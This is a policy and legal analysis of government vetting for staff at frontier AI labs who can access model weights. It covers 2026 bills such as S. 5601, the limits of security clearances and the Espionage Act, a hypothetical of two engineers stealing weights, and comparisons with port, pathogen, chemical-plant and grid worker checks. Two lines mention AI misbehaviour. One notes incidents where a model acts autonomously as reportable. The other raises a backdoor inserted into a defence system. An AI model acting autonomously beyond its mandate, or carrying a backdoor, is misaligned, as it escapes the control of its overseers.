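Before writing to Hegseth, Banks had introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, with Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, on 29 September. According to The Vanguard USA's summary, the bill would require certain AI suppliers to tell the Defense Department how they vet personnel, control access, protect their supply chains and prevent theft or tampering with model weights. Suppliers would send this information with every bid and confirm it at least every 90 days. The department would have 180 days after the bill became law to write the detailed rules.

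Suppliers would also have to report known or suspected incidents such as espionage, sabotage and unauthorised access. They would have 72 hours to report anything that posed an acute national security risk, and the Secretary would then have seven days to inform the House and Senate armed services committees. The notification system grew out of Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, which she introduced in June. Under that earlier bill, reportable incidents include theft of model weights and certain cases in which a model acts autonomously, which vetting employees would not prevent.

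A company would have to meet two tests for S. 5601 to apply:

- It has, or is seeking, Defense Department contracts worth at least $100 million in total for AI systems or services that use them.
- It spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the three years before the contract, counting affiliated companies, or it uses a model from a company that did.

A lab that spends $5 billion on research and has $150 million in Pentagon contracts would have to report, but a lab that spends the same amount and sells only to businesses and the public would not, even if its models were better and its staff checks worse. A foreign state that wants the weights has no reason to care whether the Pentagon is a customer. The second test also covers companies that build military products on someone else's model. Those companies would have to report, but the lab that made the model might not,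 although its employees are the ones who can copy it.

The bill is limited in this way because it uses the Pentagon's power as a buyer. Banks argued that the department needs "visibility" to stop insider threats as it relies more on frontier labs. In his October letter, according to IANS, he warned that a malicious employee could reveal how the military uses AI, steal model weights or insert a backdoor into a defence system. He cited the January conviction of a former Google engineer for economic espionage and argued that private companies could not deal with the threat alone.

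S. 5601 would still leave vetting to the companies. Under the reported terms, no agency would investigate lab employees, and the companies' own checks would not have to meet a minimum standard. A supplier could report that it checks only criminal records and still comply. The department could at least compare suppliers, and it might then buy from another one or press for better screening. The bill would also have the department issue voluntary guidance on insider threats and send Congress a report within a year.

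### Other bills

Representative Ronny Jackson of Texas offered a milder version in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would have the Pentagon write expressly voluntary guidance for its AI contractors within 180 days. The guidance would cover personnel vetting and identify the categories of jobs, models and equipment that need extra protection. That could help labs decide whom to examine closely, which vetting proposals often leave vague. The amendment has no spending threshold, so smaller contractors would receive the guidance too.

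The American AI Security Act would impose mandatory reviews, but of models rather than staff. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, sponsor the bill. Gottheimer announced it on 18 September and introduced it on 10 November, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Developers would have to give the NSA access to powerful models before release, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable once by another 30, to determine whether a model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

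Neither MeriTalk nor New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* mentions any provision on vetting lab staff. In November, Gottheimer argued about who should test the models, saying that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. The reviews would also come too late to prevent theft while a lab is still using a model internally.

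The reported terms of other recent proposals also don't mention vetting lab staff. Cybersecurity Dive describes a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to publish plans for managing their models' risks and hire licensed auditors to check their compliance with those plans. An auditor might look at staff screening if a developer had included it in its plan. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* summarises four bills on AI and cybersecurity introduced in November. One would bring specialists from private companies and universities into CISA through a pilot programme. These specialists would be helping the government, unlike colleagues who stayed at the lab.

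An older bill, the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act*, comes closest to considering clearances. Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, introduced it in the House in June 2025, and FedScoop reported on a Senate version by Todd Young and Mark Kelly. As introduced, the House bill would have the NSA write an "AI Security Playbook" for protecting advanced AI from theft by foreign states and other capable attackers. The NSA would interview developers, visit their facilities and identify the models and research insights that would most help a thief. Part of the playbook would be unclassified so that companies could use it.

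The NSA would also have to identify any level of security that a lab could reach only with substantial government involvement, and describe how that involvement might work. It would have to consider a hypothetical project to build advanced AI in a highly secure government environment, including "personnel vetting and security clearance adjudication processes". The NSA would therefore study clearances for people in a government-run project, but this provision would not offer them to staff at private labs. Under LaHood's bill, identifying those security levels also would not authorize any regulation or enforcement.

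The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. Sponsors who want to continue would have to reintroduce their bills.

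## What does a clearance mean when nothing is classified?

An agency that clears someone has decided that the government can trust that person with its secrets. The decision doesn't affect who may see a private company's files. A lab can show its weights to a new hire, sell them, or publish them without any agency's approval, unless export law or a contract requires it. If the government cleared half of a lab's engineers, the lab could still give the other half the same access. A clearance would therefore protect the weights only through its other legal effects, and most of those also depend on classified information.

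### Eligibility and need

In 1994 Congress told the President to write procedures for access to classified information (formerly *50 USC 435*, since renumbered). President Clinton issued them in *Executive Order 12968* (1995), which later presidents have amended. Under Clinton's text, a person needs access only if they require classified information "to perform or assist in a lawful and authorized governmental function". An engineer who keeps a commercial training cluster running performs no such function, even if they could do the country great damage.

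The order covers people who work for an agency or for its contractors, licensees and grantees. An agency head may add others who act on the agency's behalf. That would allow an agency to clear an outside AI expert who advises it, but not several hundred engineers who don't advise the government or need its files.

Agencies can't clear people as a precaution either. The order forbids them to request or approve eligibility beyond actual requirements, or to grant it solely to let someone enter a controlled area. If workers might see classified information by accident, an agency may investigate them and approve their entry without clearing them, but this provision also applies only where classified information is present.

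In one situation, Clinton's order does let agencies investigate people who will never see American secrets. The FBI, the State Department and other investigating agencies may check someone in the United States for a foreign government's own security programme, if the person consents. The order has no similar provision for private American employers.

To grant a clearance, an adjudicator must find that a person's history affirmatively shows loyalty to the United States, honesty and sound judgment, and must resolve any doubt in favour of national security. A refusal may therefore mean only that the adjudicator could not settle a doubt. That standard is reasonable for deciding who reads an intelligence report, but at a lab, a researcher who can't work without access to the model weights could lose the job over a doubt nobody confirmed.

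### The citizenship rule

Ordinarily, only US citizens can become eligible for access to classified information. An agency may give a non-citizen limited access, for a specific project only, if it has compelling reasons and the person has special expertise. The information can't be more sensitive than what the government would release to that person's country, and investigators must be able to adequately investigate the person's previous ten years. For a researcher who moved from Beijing six years ago, that includes four years in China. Only the agency head or a designated senior official can make an exception to these requirements, and only to further substantial national security interests.

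The citizenship requirement for clearances is stricter than export law, which treats permanent residents like citizens. For example, the June 2026 letter to Anthropic did not restrict permanent residents. But an Indian researcher with permanent residency could not get an ordinary clearance. If a lab required one for access to its weights, it would lose that researcher and every colleague on a visa.

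The comparison with what the government would release to another country also makes little sense for private weights, because no official has assigned them a classification level. But the rule applies only to classified information, so Congress or an agency could design a separate check for access to weights and open it to non-citizens. Just Security's proposal to adapt the federal guidelines for foreign staff depends on such a check being possible.

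### What the government can classify

The obvious way to give a clearance some effect is to classify the weights. President Obama set the main conditions for doing so in Executive Order 13526 of 2009, which appears to be still in force in December 2026. An official with the proper authority must make the decision and be able to describe the damage that disclosure could cause. The information must fall into one of the order's categories, which include scientific and technological matters relating to national security. The government must also own or control the information, or have produced it or had it produced.

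A dangerous commercial model could meet every condition for classification except government ownership, production or control. If a lab trains a model with its own money on its own cluster and finds that the model can write malware, that danger alone doesn't give officials the power to classify the weights. As the Congressional Research Service explains in *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*, classification policy aims to protect "government-held information". Nuclear weapons information is an exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act, it is secret from its creation, whoever produces it, according to Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?*.

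When an agency pays a lab to train a model for it, the weights are "produced for" the government, and an official may classify them if they meet the other conditions. The custom models that OpenAI wants to train on classified data would be an example. An agency that only subscribes to a lab's commercial model does not gain ownership or control of its weights.

Testing a lab's model probably wouldn't make its weights classifiable either. Obama's order defines control as the power of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it, and an agency doesn't originate a lab's weights by testing them. It can classify its own test results, though. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, points out that developers without clearances may not learn how their own models are judged. An engineer who is allowed to copy the weights could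 therefore be barred from seeing the test results.

### What would survive without secrets

Someone who receives a clearance takes on several obligations, the first of which is the standard nondisclosure agreement. The signer promises the government to protect classified information for life, and the government can sue over a breach and claim any profits from it. The agreement covers only classified information, so if an engineer who had signed it emailed a commercial model's unclassified weights to a competitor, the lab could sue under the employment contract, but the government would have no claim under the agreement.

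Some criminal laws also cover only classified material. A contractor who removes classified documents without authority can go to prison under 18 USC 1924, but that law doesn't apply to the theft of unclassified model weights, even if the thief holds a clearance.

Reporting duties would still exist but would mostly have little effect. The order requires everyone who holds a clearance to report contacts with people who seek unauthorised access to classified information. An engineer would have no duty under this provision to report a foreign intelligence officer who asked only about model weights, which are not classified. A 2017 directive also requires cleared people to report foreign travel and many foreign contacts, but it applies only to those who work for the executive branch or on its behalf. Labs could write a better rule that requires their own staff to report anyone who asks about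 weights.

Revocation is a serious penalty for an ordinary defence worker, who can't do a classified job without a clearance. The order provides for a written explanation, a chance to reply and an appeal to a panel before a revocation becomes final. However, it creates no enforceable rights, and the Supreme Court limited judicial review of such decisions in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). At a lab with no classified work, a revocation would not directly affect the engineer's access, and the lab would have to decide for itself whether to withdraw that access.

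Lying on the questionnaire would still be a crime. Under 18 USC 1001, a person who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement in a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction can go to prison for up to five years. The statement does not have to involve classified information. An applicant who hid a payment from a foreign government could face prosecution even if the job involved only privately owned model weights, as long as the agency had authority to do the vetting.

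Lying on a government questionnaire can be a federal crime, which is an advantage over the "Private SF-86" in the SL5 draft standard. A lab can dismiss someone who lies on its own form, but the lie is not normally a federal crime if the lab doesn't share the form. If the lab tells applicants that it will pass their answers to an agency for vetting, lying in those answers may be a federal crime too.

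### Does the Espionage Act cover private weights?

The main section of the Espionage Act, 18 USC 793, is the best reason to doubt that secrecy law depends wholly on classification. Most of its wording dates from 1917, before the modern classification system existed, and it protects information connected with "the national defense", whether or not an official has classified it. In *New York Times v United States*, the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, Justice White contrasted section 798 of the same title, which covers classified information about codes and communications intelligence, with other sections that he said cast "a wider net".

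The Supreme Court had approved a broad reading thirty years earlier in *Gorin v. United States*. Mihail Gorin, a Soviet agent, paid Salich, a civilian investigator for US Naval Intelligence, for the contents of more than fifty reports, mostly about Japanese activities on the west coast. The two men argued that the Act protected only the places and things it listed, such as forts, ships and codebooks. Otherwise, they said, a jury could convict someone for sending a crop report abroad.

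Justice Reed, writing for the Court in 1941, rejected the argument. He took national defence to mean the armed forces "and the related activities of national preparedness". He reasoned that the law was still clear enough to obey because prosecutors had to prove that the accused intended the information to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or had reason to believe it would. Prosecutors did not have to show that the foreign nation was an enemy. The jury would decide whether a particular document was connected with national defence.

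A federal appeals court set a limit four years later. Edmund Heine, a naturalised American, collected information on the American aircraft industry for Volkswagen from magazines, technical catalogues, letters to manufacturers and conversations at the New York World's Fair. He sent his reports through addresses in New York and Lima to avoid detection. In *United States v. Heine*, Judge Learned Hand (1945) threw out his espionage conviction because anyone willing to do the work could lawfully have found the same facts, which the armed services had never asked manufacturers to withhold.

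Hand worried that a broader reading would make it a crime to send a foreign friend a railway map or a book on physics, because every part of the economy matters in a modern war. He took the armed services' failure to suppress information as evidence that they consented to its spread.

Prosecutors applying the Act to stolen weights could easily distinguish Heine's case. The information he gathered was lawfully available, while a lab keeps its weights behind access controls. Hand therefore did not decide whether the Act protects secrets that a company keeps on its own initiative. Prosecutors could also point out that the 1917 Act listed factories among the protected places, so Congress didn't limit it to government buildings. If the armed forces used a lab's model to find weaknesses in enemy networks, the model's connection with defence would be clear.

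The defence would reply that the lab, not the government, was keeping the weights secret. The lab could have published them the day before the theft, and no official could have used the classification system to stop it. Later decisions give this argument some support. In *United States v. Rosen* (2006), a federal trial judge required prosecutors to show that the government itself closely held the information. That case concerned government secrets, so the judge had no reason to consider a company's, but his wording would still help the defence.

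An export control order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 would help prosecutors. It would show that officials had tried to keep a particular model from foreigners, which would weaken the claim that the government had never thought the weights worth withholding. But restricting foreign access is different from deciding that the government owns or controls a secret.

The jury would still have to find a connection with defence, and a model's general usefulness makes that hard to judge. The trial judge in Gorin's case told jurors to distinguish information about a thing's peacetime use from information about its wartime use. A model's weights can't be divided this way, because the same numbers that let it repair a company's software may let it attack a power station. Secrecy alone would not settle the question. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Drummond* (1965), the trial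 judge had defined national defence by the subject of the information as well as by whether the public could get it.

Another difficulty comes from the part of section 793 that punishes giving defence information to someone "not entitled to receive it". Courts can use the classification rules to decide who is entitled to government documents, but the only rules for private weights are the lab's own. A New York court read this provision broadly in *Matter of Posen v. United Aircraft Prods* (1952), when it held that the policy behind the law overrode private litigants' rights. But a state court's reading in a dispute with an aircraft company is weak support for convicting an AI engineer.

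No court appears to have decided whether the Act covers a commercial model's weights. A prosecution would probably be most likely to succeed if someone stole the weights of a model the American armed forces already relied on and passed them to a foreign government. The thief's clearance would not affect whether the weights counted as national defence information, and an uncleared engineer could commit the same crime.

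### Two engineers copy the same weights

Suppose Ruth and Daniel, both US citizens, work on the same training cluster. Ruth has a Top Secret clearance because she spends one day a week on a classified Pentagon project, and Daniel has none. In December 2026, each copies the weights of an unreleased commercial model, which contain nothing from Ruth's project, and gives them to a foreign intelligence officer.

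Ruth and Daniel have both committed economic espionage under 18 USC 1831, which covers stealing trade secrets while knowing or intending that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Each faces up to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine. If they had sold the weights to an American start-up instead, prosecutors could use 18 USC 1832, the ordinary trade-secret offence, which carries up to ten years. Under both statutes, the lab must have taken reasonable measures to keep the weights secret, and the weights must have economic value because others don't have them. If the lab had left the files open to everyone on its network, Ruth and Daniel would have the same defence.

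Trade-secret law has a gap that could matter for AI. If Daniel posted the weights online because he believed everyone should have them, prosecutors using section 1832 would have to prove that he intended someone other than the lab to benefit economically, which he might dispute. The Espionage Act requires no such proof against a person who publishes secret defence documents.

Their legal risk under export law depends on the date as well as the recipient. In the June letter to Anthropic, the Commerce Secretary threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg News' *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that this was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The letter made no exception for people an agency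 had vetted.

When the Commerce Department exempted trusted organisations from the controls on Mythos 5, it also exempted their foreign employees, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* in Tech Policy Press. A foreign engineer's access therefore depended on whether their employer was on the list of trusted organisations.

Those controls ended on 30 June (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, 2026). The Biden administration had also created a general export control specifically for the weights of advanced models, but the Trump administration had said it would not enforce the regulation containing it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that a new rule on chips and data centres removed this control. The new rule took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU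 Remote Access*, 2026). Ruth and Daniel could still break export law by giving the weights to a sanctioned country or to certain foreign military intelligence services. The government could also send their lab a new letter.

Some of the law here is unsettled, but none of the open questions below depends on whether the engineer has a clearance. A Harvard Law Review essay on the June letter raises the question of whether an AI company exports anything when a foreign person sends a prompt and receives an answer. Handing over a complete copy of the weights looks much more like an ordinary export. Members of Congress also questioned the Commerce Department about the legal authority it had used (*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, published by Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026).

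The court upheld Heine's separate conviction for conspiring to act as an unregistered foreign agent, even though the facts he sent abroad were public. Ruth and Daniel could face a modern version of that charge for working under a foreign government's direction without notifying the Attorney General.

Ruth does face some extra risk. If she hid her contact with the intelligence officer on her security questionnaire, she could be charged with making false statements. To get access to secrets for her Pentagon project, she also had to agree to let government investigators obtain her bank, credit and travel records for as long as she has access and three years afterwards. They can use that consent if they have credible information that she has money she can't explain, even if they don't suspect her of leaking anything classified. They might therefore catch her sooner than Daniel, because they would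 normally need some other legal power to obtain his bank records.

| Law or rule | Ruth, cleared | Daniel, not cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Economic espionage, 18 USC 1831 | Up to 15 years | Up to 15 years |
| Export law | Depends on recipient and current controls | The same |
| Espionage Act, 18 USC 793 | Possible but untested | Possible but untested |
| Laws limited to classified information | Don't apply to these weights | Don't apply to these weights |
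| Government nondisclosure agreement | Signed, but doesn't cover the weights | Not signed |
| False statements, 18 USC 1001 | Applies if she lied during vetting | No vetting form to lie on |
| Loss of clearance | Likely, which would end her Pentagon work | Nothing to lose |
| Access to bank records by consent | Yes, on stated grounds | No |

### Advice or a condition of access

If a lab's weights stay unclassified, government vetting can be advice to the employer. An agency investigates an engineer and tells the lab whether it sees a problem, and the lab decides whether to act on the finding. NSPM-11's offer to assist companies with vetting fits this model. An engineer who lost a job over the advice could not use the order's appeal procedure, because no agency would have denied them eligibility for classified information.

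Agencies might also have to give advice without explaining it. Clinton's order restricts where an agency can send bank and travel records that it obtains through a cleared person's consent. The agency can share them with other agencies in certain cases, but the order has no provision for sharing them with a private employer. If the agency was concerned about Ruth's debts, the lab might learn only that the agency advised against giving her access.

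Vetting would have more force if a contract made it a condition of access. A lab could require in its employment agreements that staff receive a favourable government finding before handling weights. It could then dismiss people who refused vetting, subject to employment law, but it could also drop the requirement whenever it needed to hire quickly. An agency that buys AI services could make vetting a term of the purchase and cancel the contract if the lab broke it. This would bind only labs that want the agency's business, and the agency might have to pay more for the restriction.

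Congress could pass a statute that bars every frontier lab from giving unvetted people access to specified weights and sets penalties for violations. Congress already requires checks for some private workers who handle no classified information, including people at nuclear power plants. The statute could also define who is entitled to receive the weights, which would remove one obstacle to using the Espionage Act against someone who stole them. Prosecutors would still have to show that the weights related to national defence.

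Congress would have to define the grounds for refusal carefully. In *United States v. Robel* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a law that barred members of certain communist organisations from working in defence plants. The law punished membership alone, without requiring proof that a particular worker was likely to spy or commit sabotage.

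## Where does the government already vet private workers who see no secrets?

Without classifying anything, Congress has several times barred private workers from a place or a material until someone has checked their records. These laws cover dockworkers, microbiologists, airport baggage handlers, drivers of petrol tankers, and people with unescorted access to nuclear plants. Most followed the attacks of September 2001, when Congress was mainly worried about terrorists.

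Three programmes are especially useful comparisons for a possible vetting scheme at AI labs. The Transportation Worker Identification Credential is a card for people who work at ports. The FBI's security risk assessment covers people who handle dangerous pathogens and toxins. The Personnel Surety Program checked workers at chemical plants until its legal authority lapsed in July 2023.

| | Ports | Pathogens and toxins | Chemical plants, until 2023 |
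|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | 46 USC 70105 | 42 USC 262a and 7 USC 8401 | 6 USC 622 |
| Who needs the check | Anyone who enters secure areas without an escort | Anyone with access to listed agents | Staff and unescorted visitors with access to restricted areas or critical assets |
| What the government searches | Criminal, immigration and terrorism records | Criminal, immigration and national security records | The terrorist watchlist |
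| Who decides | Transportation Security Administration (TSA) | Health or Agriculture Department, on the FBI's findings | CISA compared the names; the plant controlled access |
| What the employer learns | Whether the worker got a card | Whether the worker has approval | Usually nothing about a match |
| Non-citizens | Permanent residents and some temporary workers | Most lawful residents, with exceptions for some nationalities | Yes |
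| Appeal | To the agency; a judge can review a refused waiver | In writing within 180 days | Request to correct wrong data |
| Fee | $124 | None | None |
| Renewal | Every 5 years, with continuous checks | Every 3 years | Continuous checks while the name stayed on file |

### The port card

Under the U.S. Code's *Transportation worker identification credentials*, nobody may enter the secure part of a port or ship without a card or an escort who has one. The law forbids anyone to admit a person who has neither, so a port operator breaks it if its guard lets such a person in. Cardholders also need the operator's authorisation to be in a given secure area. Each operator marks out its secure areas in a plan that the Coast Guard approves, and can leave out places such as the lobby.

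TSA, which is part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), takes each applicant's fingerprints and searches criminal, immigration and terrorism databases. It doesn't interview the applicant's neighbours or ask about debts and foreign relatives. Congress told the agency to issue the card unless it finds one of the listed reasons to refuse. Convictions for espionage, treason, terrorism and murder disqualify an applicant for life, although the law allows waivers. Felonies such as fraud, bribery, smuggling and drug dealing disqualify an applicant for seven years after conviction or five years after release from prison. The agency may also refuse anyone the government could deport, or who "otherwise poses a terrorism security risk".

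A port applicant with a clean record gets the benefit of the doubt, unlike someone seeking a clearance. The applicant also gets an answer much sooner, because the law gives TSA 30 days to respond to a new application. An operator may let applicants work under escort while they wait.

The employer may learn only whether the worker received a card. If TSA intends to refuse a card, it tells the worker why, and the worker can appeal or ask for a waiver. If TSA refuses the waiver, an administrative law judge can review the case. When the refusal rests on classified evidence, a judge with a clearance reads the evidence in private, and the worker can get an unclassified summary. A disqualified worker can still get a card if the employer makes other security arrangements that the department accepts.

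The National Employment Law Project, a workers' advocacy group, reports in its *Scorecard on the Post-9/11 Port Worker Background Checks* that TSA required every port worker to have a card by April 2009 but failed to issue cards to many who had applied on time. Thousands of them, largely African American and Latino men, waited seven months on average and could not work in the meantime.

More recent problems have been with controlling entry to sites. GAO's *Transportation Worker Identification Credential* (2026) counted 83 violations and 888 less serious deficiencies at about 3,400 regulated sites in fiscal years 2019 to 2024. The card rules make up 5 percent of the Coast Guard's inspection checklist but accounted for 38 percent of the violations its inspectors found. Many involved people without an escort in secure areas. The Coast Guard had reported that at least 99 percent of sites complied,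 but that figure left out the 888 deficiencies.

TSA keeps checking cardholders after approving them and publishes a list of the cards it cancels. But only cruise terminals must use electronic readers that compare each card with the list. At other sites a guard would have to look up an eight-digit number in a spreadsheet, and port officials told GAO that guards often don't. In one case, a worker whose card TSA had cancelled got in with his father's card. The Coast Guard's own inspectors have checked cards by eye since a change to a TSA server in 2024 made their readers useless.

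Electronic readers could fix this, but the Coast Guard has postponed its requirement that sites with dangerous bulk cargo use them, from 2018 to 2029. GAO's *Transportation Worker Identification Credential* (2013) found the results of a reader trial unreliable and called for a new assessment of the security benefits. In 2022 RAND found that many sites the Coast Guard had classed as free of dangerous bulk cargo had reported such cargo in other data. Officials from one port committee told GAO they had spent $500,000 replacing more than 100 readers after TSA changed how the devices download the list of cancelled cards.

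We can't tell from these figures whether TSA refuses the right people. About 2.3 million people held a card in December 2025, and if all of them paid the full fee every five years, they would pay a total of about $57 million a year. The security benefit is hard to estimate because nobody knows how many attacks would have happened without the card.

### Pathogens and toxins

In autumn 2001, anthrax spores sent through the mail killed five people. Within weeks, Congress made it a crime for certain "restricted persons" to possess the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, which the government calls select agents. These include the anthrax bacterium, the Ebola virus and ricin, but most research on them is unclassified. In 2002, Congress required laboratories that hold select agents to register and to submit the names of everyone who needs access.

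Each worker gives the FBI fingerprints and a form. The FBI looks for facts that make someone a restricted person, such as a felony conviction, illegal drug use, commitment to a mental institution or a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces. It also reports whether any federal law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects the person of being an agent of a foreign power, which neither of the other two programmes checks directly. It reports any such suspicion of terrorism or involvement with violent organisations too.

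The Health or Agriculture Department must refuse access to a restricted person. If an agency only suspects someone, the department can refuse, limit or allow access after consulting the Attorney General. A person can therefore lose access to a pathogen without a conviction, based on evidence they may never see in full.

Citizenship matters less here than for a clearance. The law bars people in the country unlawfully. It also bars nationals of countries the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism, such as Iran, unless they are permanent residents. A Chinese scientist on an ordinary work visa can qualify.

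A search of records can miss someone who is dangerous for reasons the search doesn't cover. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked at the Army's biodefence laboratory for decades, sent the anthrax letters. He died in 2008 before any trial. A panel led by a psychiatrist later found that he had a long history of mental illness, and that his medical records contained enough to disqualify him if anyone had pursued them.

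Since 2013, laboratories with the most dangerous agents have also had to assess each worker's suitability themselves before giving access, and watch for warning signs afterwards. These checks cover behaviour that only colleagues are likely to notice, and they supplement the government's search of files that employers cannot see. In 2009, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government, had recommended against a uniform national reliability programme, partly because there was little evidence that such screening predicts who will become a threat.

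The government publishes counts of the FBI's checks and refusals. These counts are weak evidence that the checks prevent misuse, because someone refused over an old felony conviction might never have misused a pathogen.

### Chemical plants

Congress first told DHS to regulate security at high-risk chemical plants in 2006. The U.S. Code's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program* (2021) assigned this work to CISA and required the agency to identify high-risk plants and set performance standards for them. By 2023, CISA had classed about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk.

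CISA lists four checks that these plants had to run on people with access to restricted areas or critical assets: identity, criminal history, the right to work and terrorist ties. A company could do the first three with private background checks and documents. It could not search the government's terrorist watchlist, so CISA checked for terrorist ties. The agency started with the highest-risk plants in 2015 and extended the vetting to the rest through its *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards; Personnel Surety Program Implementation Notice* (2019).

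A plant could send a worker's name and date of birth directly to CISA, or rely on another federal programme that had already vetted the worker, for example by scanning their port card. It could also just look at the badge, although CISA warned that a guard might not notice if it was forged or cancelled.

A sample notice in CISA's *CFATS Personnel Surety Program* (2023) told workers that the Department of Homeland Security might share their data with law enforcement or intelligence agencies. A request for more information did not mean a worker was on the watchlist, because the government might only need to rule out someone with a similar name. CISA did not routinely tell the chemical plant about a match. It left law enforcement to follow up, and would contact the plant when it needed to prevent a serious threat.

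Congress had extended the programme four times with support from both parties. The House passed another extension in July 2023, but the Senate left for its summer break without voting on it, as HSToday's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess* reported. The programme was still lapsed in mid-November 2026, largely because one senator objected, according to CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection*. Companies may still run their own background checks, but the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* notes that they can no longer submit names to be checked against the watchlist.

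Before the lapse, CISA vetted about 9,000 names a month. CISA estimated that in the first four months after it, plants had to decide whether to give access to about 36,000 employees the agency had not vetted. If hiring continued at the same rate, the total would have reached about 360,000 by the end of November 2026.

The best evidence on results comes from GAO's *Chemical Security* (September 2026). DHS said the programme had vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 on the terrorist watchlist, or about one in 38,000. CISA spent around $500,000 a year on it for about eight years, which is roughly $8 per person vetted and $300,000 per match, not counting what the companies spent. This may be cheap for a plant whose chemicals could kill thousands of people. But being on the watchlist doesn't prove that someone is planning an attack, and the published figures don't show what happened to the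 13.

CISA officials and all the company and industry representatives GAO interviewed said the loss of vetting was the most serious consequence of the lapse. GAO spoke to only six companies and three trade associations, all familiar with the old programme, but they would have had little reason to miss the vetting if it had been useless to them. GAO recommended that CISA find a way to vet workers for plants that want it, and ask Congress for new powers if necessary.

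DHS refused, saying that collecting personal data under a voluntary scheme would raise legal, privacy, compliance and resource problems, including the need to give people a way to correct mistakes. CISA officials added that they couldn't predict how many plants would sign up. GAO accepted that there would be difficulties but thought CISA could limit the size of the scheme. CISA had also lost many of the people who might run it, as its chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 between September 2024 and September 2025.

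Collecting the workers' data also created a risk. In January 2024, six months after the vetting stopped, hackers broke into the online portal where companies had submitted workers' names, dates of birth and other details, according to ALL4, an environmental consultancy. CISA said it found no evidence that the hackers had taken data, but it told companies about the possible exposure.

### Airports, dangerous cargo and the power grid

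TSA and the airport operator share the decision on which airport workers may enter secure areas without an escort. Under 49 USC 44936 and TSA's rules, applicants give fingerprints for an FBI criminal records check. The airport reviews the record for listed crimes in the previous ten years, while TSA checks for terrorist ties and immigration status. Non-citizens can qualify if they may lawfully work in the country. The airport issues the badge and sets its fee and expiry date.

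In 2015 the DHS inspector general tested the terrorism check by asking the National Counterterrorism Center to compare its records with those of about 900,000 airport workers. The center found 73 workers whose records contained codes linking them to terrorism. TSA had not identified them because the rules on sharing watchlist data kept it from seeing those codes. The inspector general still considered the checks for terrorist links generally effective, but the 73 cases show that an agency can run every search it is allowed to and still miss information in another agency's files.

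A driver needs a special endorsement on a commercial licence to carry dangerous cargo. A state issues the licence, but under 49 USC 5103a (reproduced by CustomsMobile), the endorsement depends on a federal finding that the driver does not pose a security risk. TSA makes that finding using the same assessment as for the port card, with similar rules on non-citizens and appeals. According to GAO, about 1.2 million people had the endorsement in December 2025. The standard fee is $85.25, or $41 in some states for a driver who already has a port card, and the assessment is valid for five years.

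Electric utilities vet their own staff. An industry body writes mandatory reliability standards, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves under section 215 of the Federal Power Act. One of these, CIP-004, covers people with electronic or unescorted physical access to important grid control systems. The utility must confirm each person's identity and check seven years of criminal history, and repeat this at least every seven years. It sets its own criteria for who passes. No federal agency searches the watchlist or hears an appeal, and the standard has no citizenship rule or government fee. When someone leaves, the utility must cut off their physical and remote access within 24 hours.

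### Would the same checks work at an AI lab?

The port law shows that Congress could make vetting compulsory at private labs without classifying anything there. Such a law could cover information as well as places. The port law lists people with access to "security sensitive information," which is unclassified, among those who can get a card.

The existing checks would usually miss the person a lab most needs to find, an engineer with a clean record who works for a foreign intelligence service. That engineer could get a port card within a month, because the port law disqualifies people for espionage only if they have been convicted of it or are under indictment for it.

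The pathogen law comes closer, because the FBI has to report suspicions that someone is a foreign agent. This would help if an American agency already had the engineer's name in a file. If a foreign service first approached the engineer after he or she joined the lab, it would help only if the agency later learned of the approach and the law required continuous checks.

Refusing access to a suspected spy might also warn them that investigators were watching. CISA's habit of leaving matches to law enforcement made some sense for chemical plants, where investigators could watch a suspect and step in before an attack. But at a lab, an engineer might copy the weights while the FBI was quietly watching. Someone would have to weigh that risk against the risk of warning the spy, possibly without the lab's knowledge.

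Weights differ from most of what these programmes protect mainly because they can be copied. A dockworker who loses access to a port can do much less harm to it, but cancelling an engineer's access does nothing about weights they have already copied. Pathogens are the nearest comparison, because a scientist can grow a large quantity from one stolen vial. But the thief still has to carry the vial out of the building, whereas someone could copy weights remotely.

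A law that regulated only access to rooms would miss much of the problem. The grid standard is a better starting point because it covers electronic access. Labs could also catch cancelled approvals more easily than ports can, because their systems could check a list automatically whenever someone tried to log in, without a guard having to search a spreadsheet.

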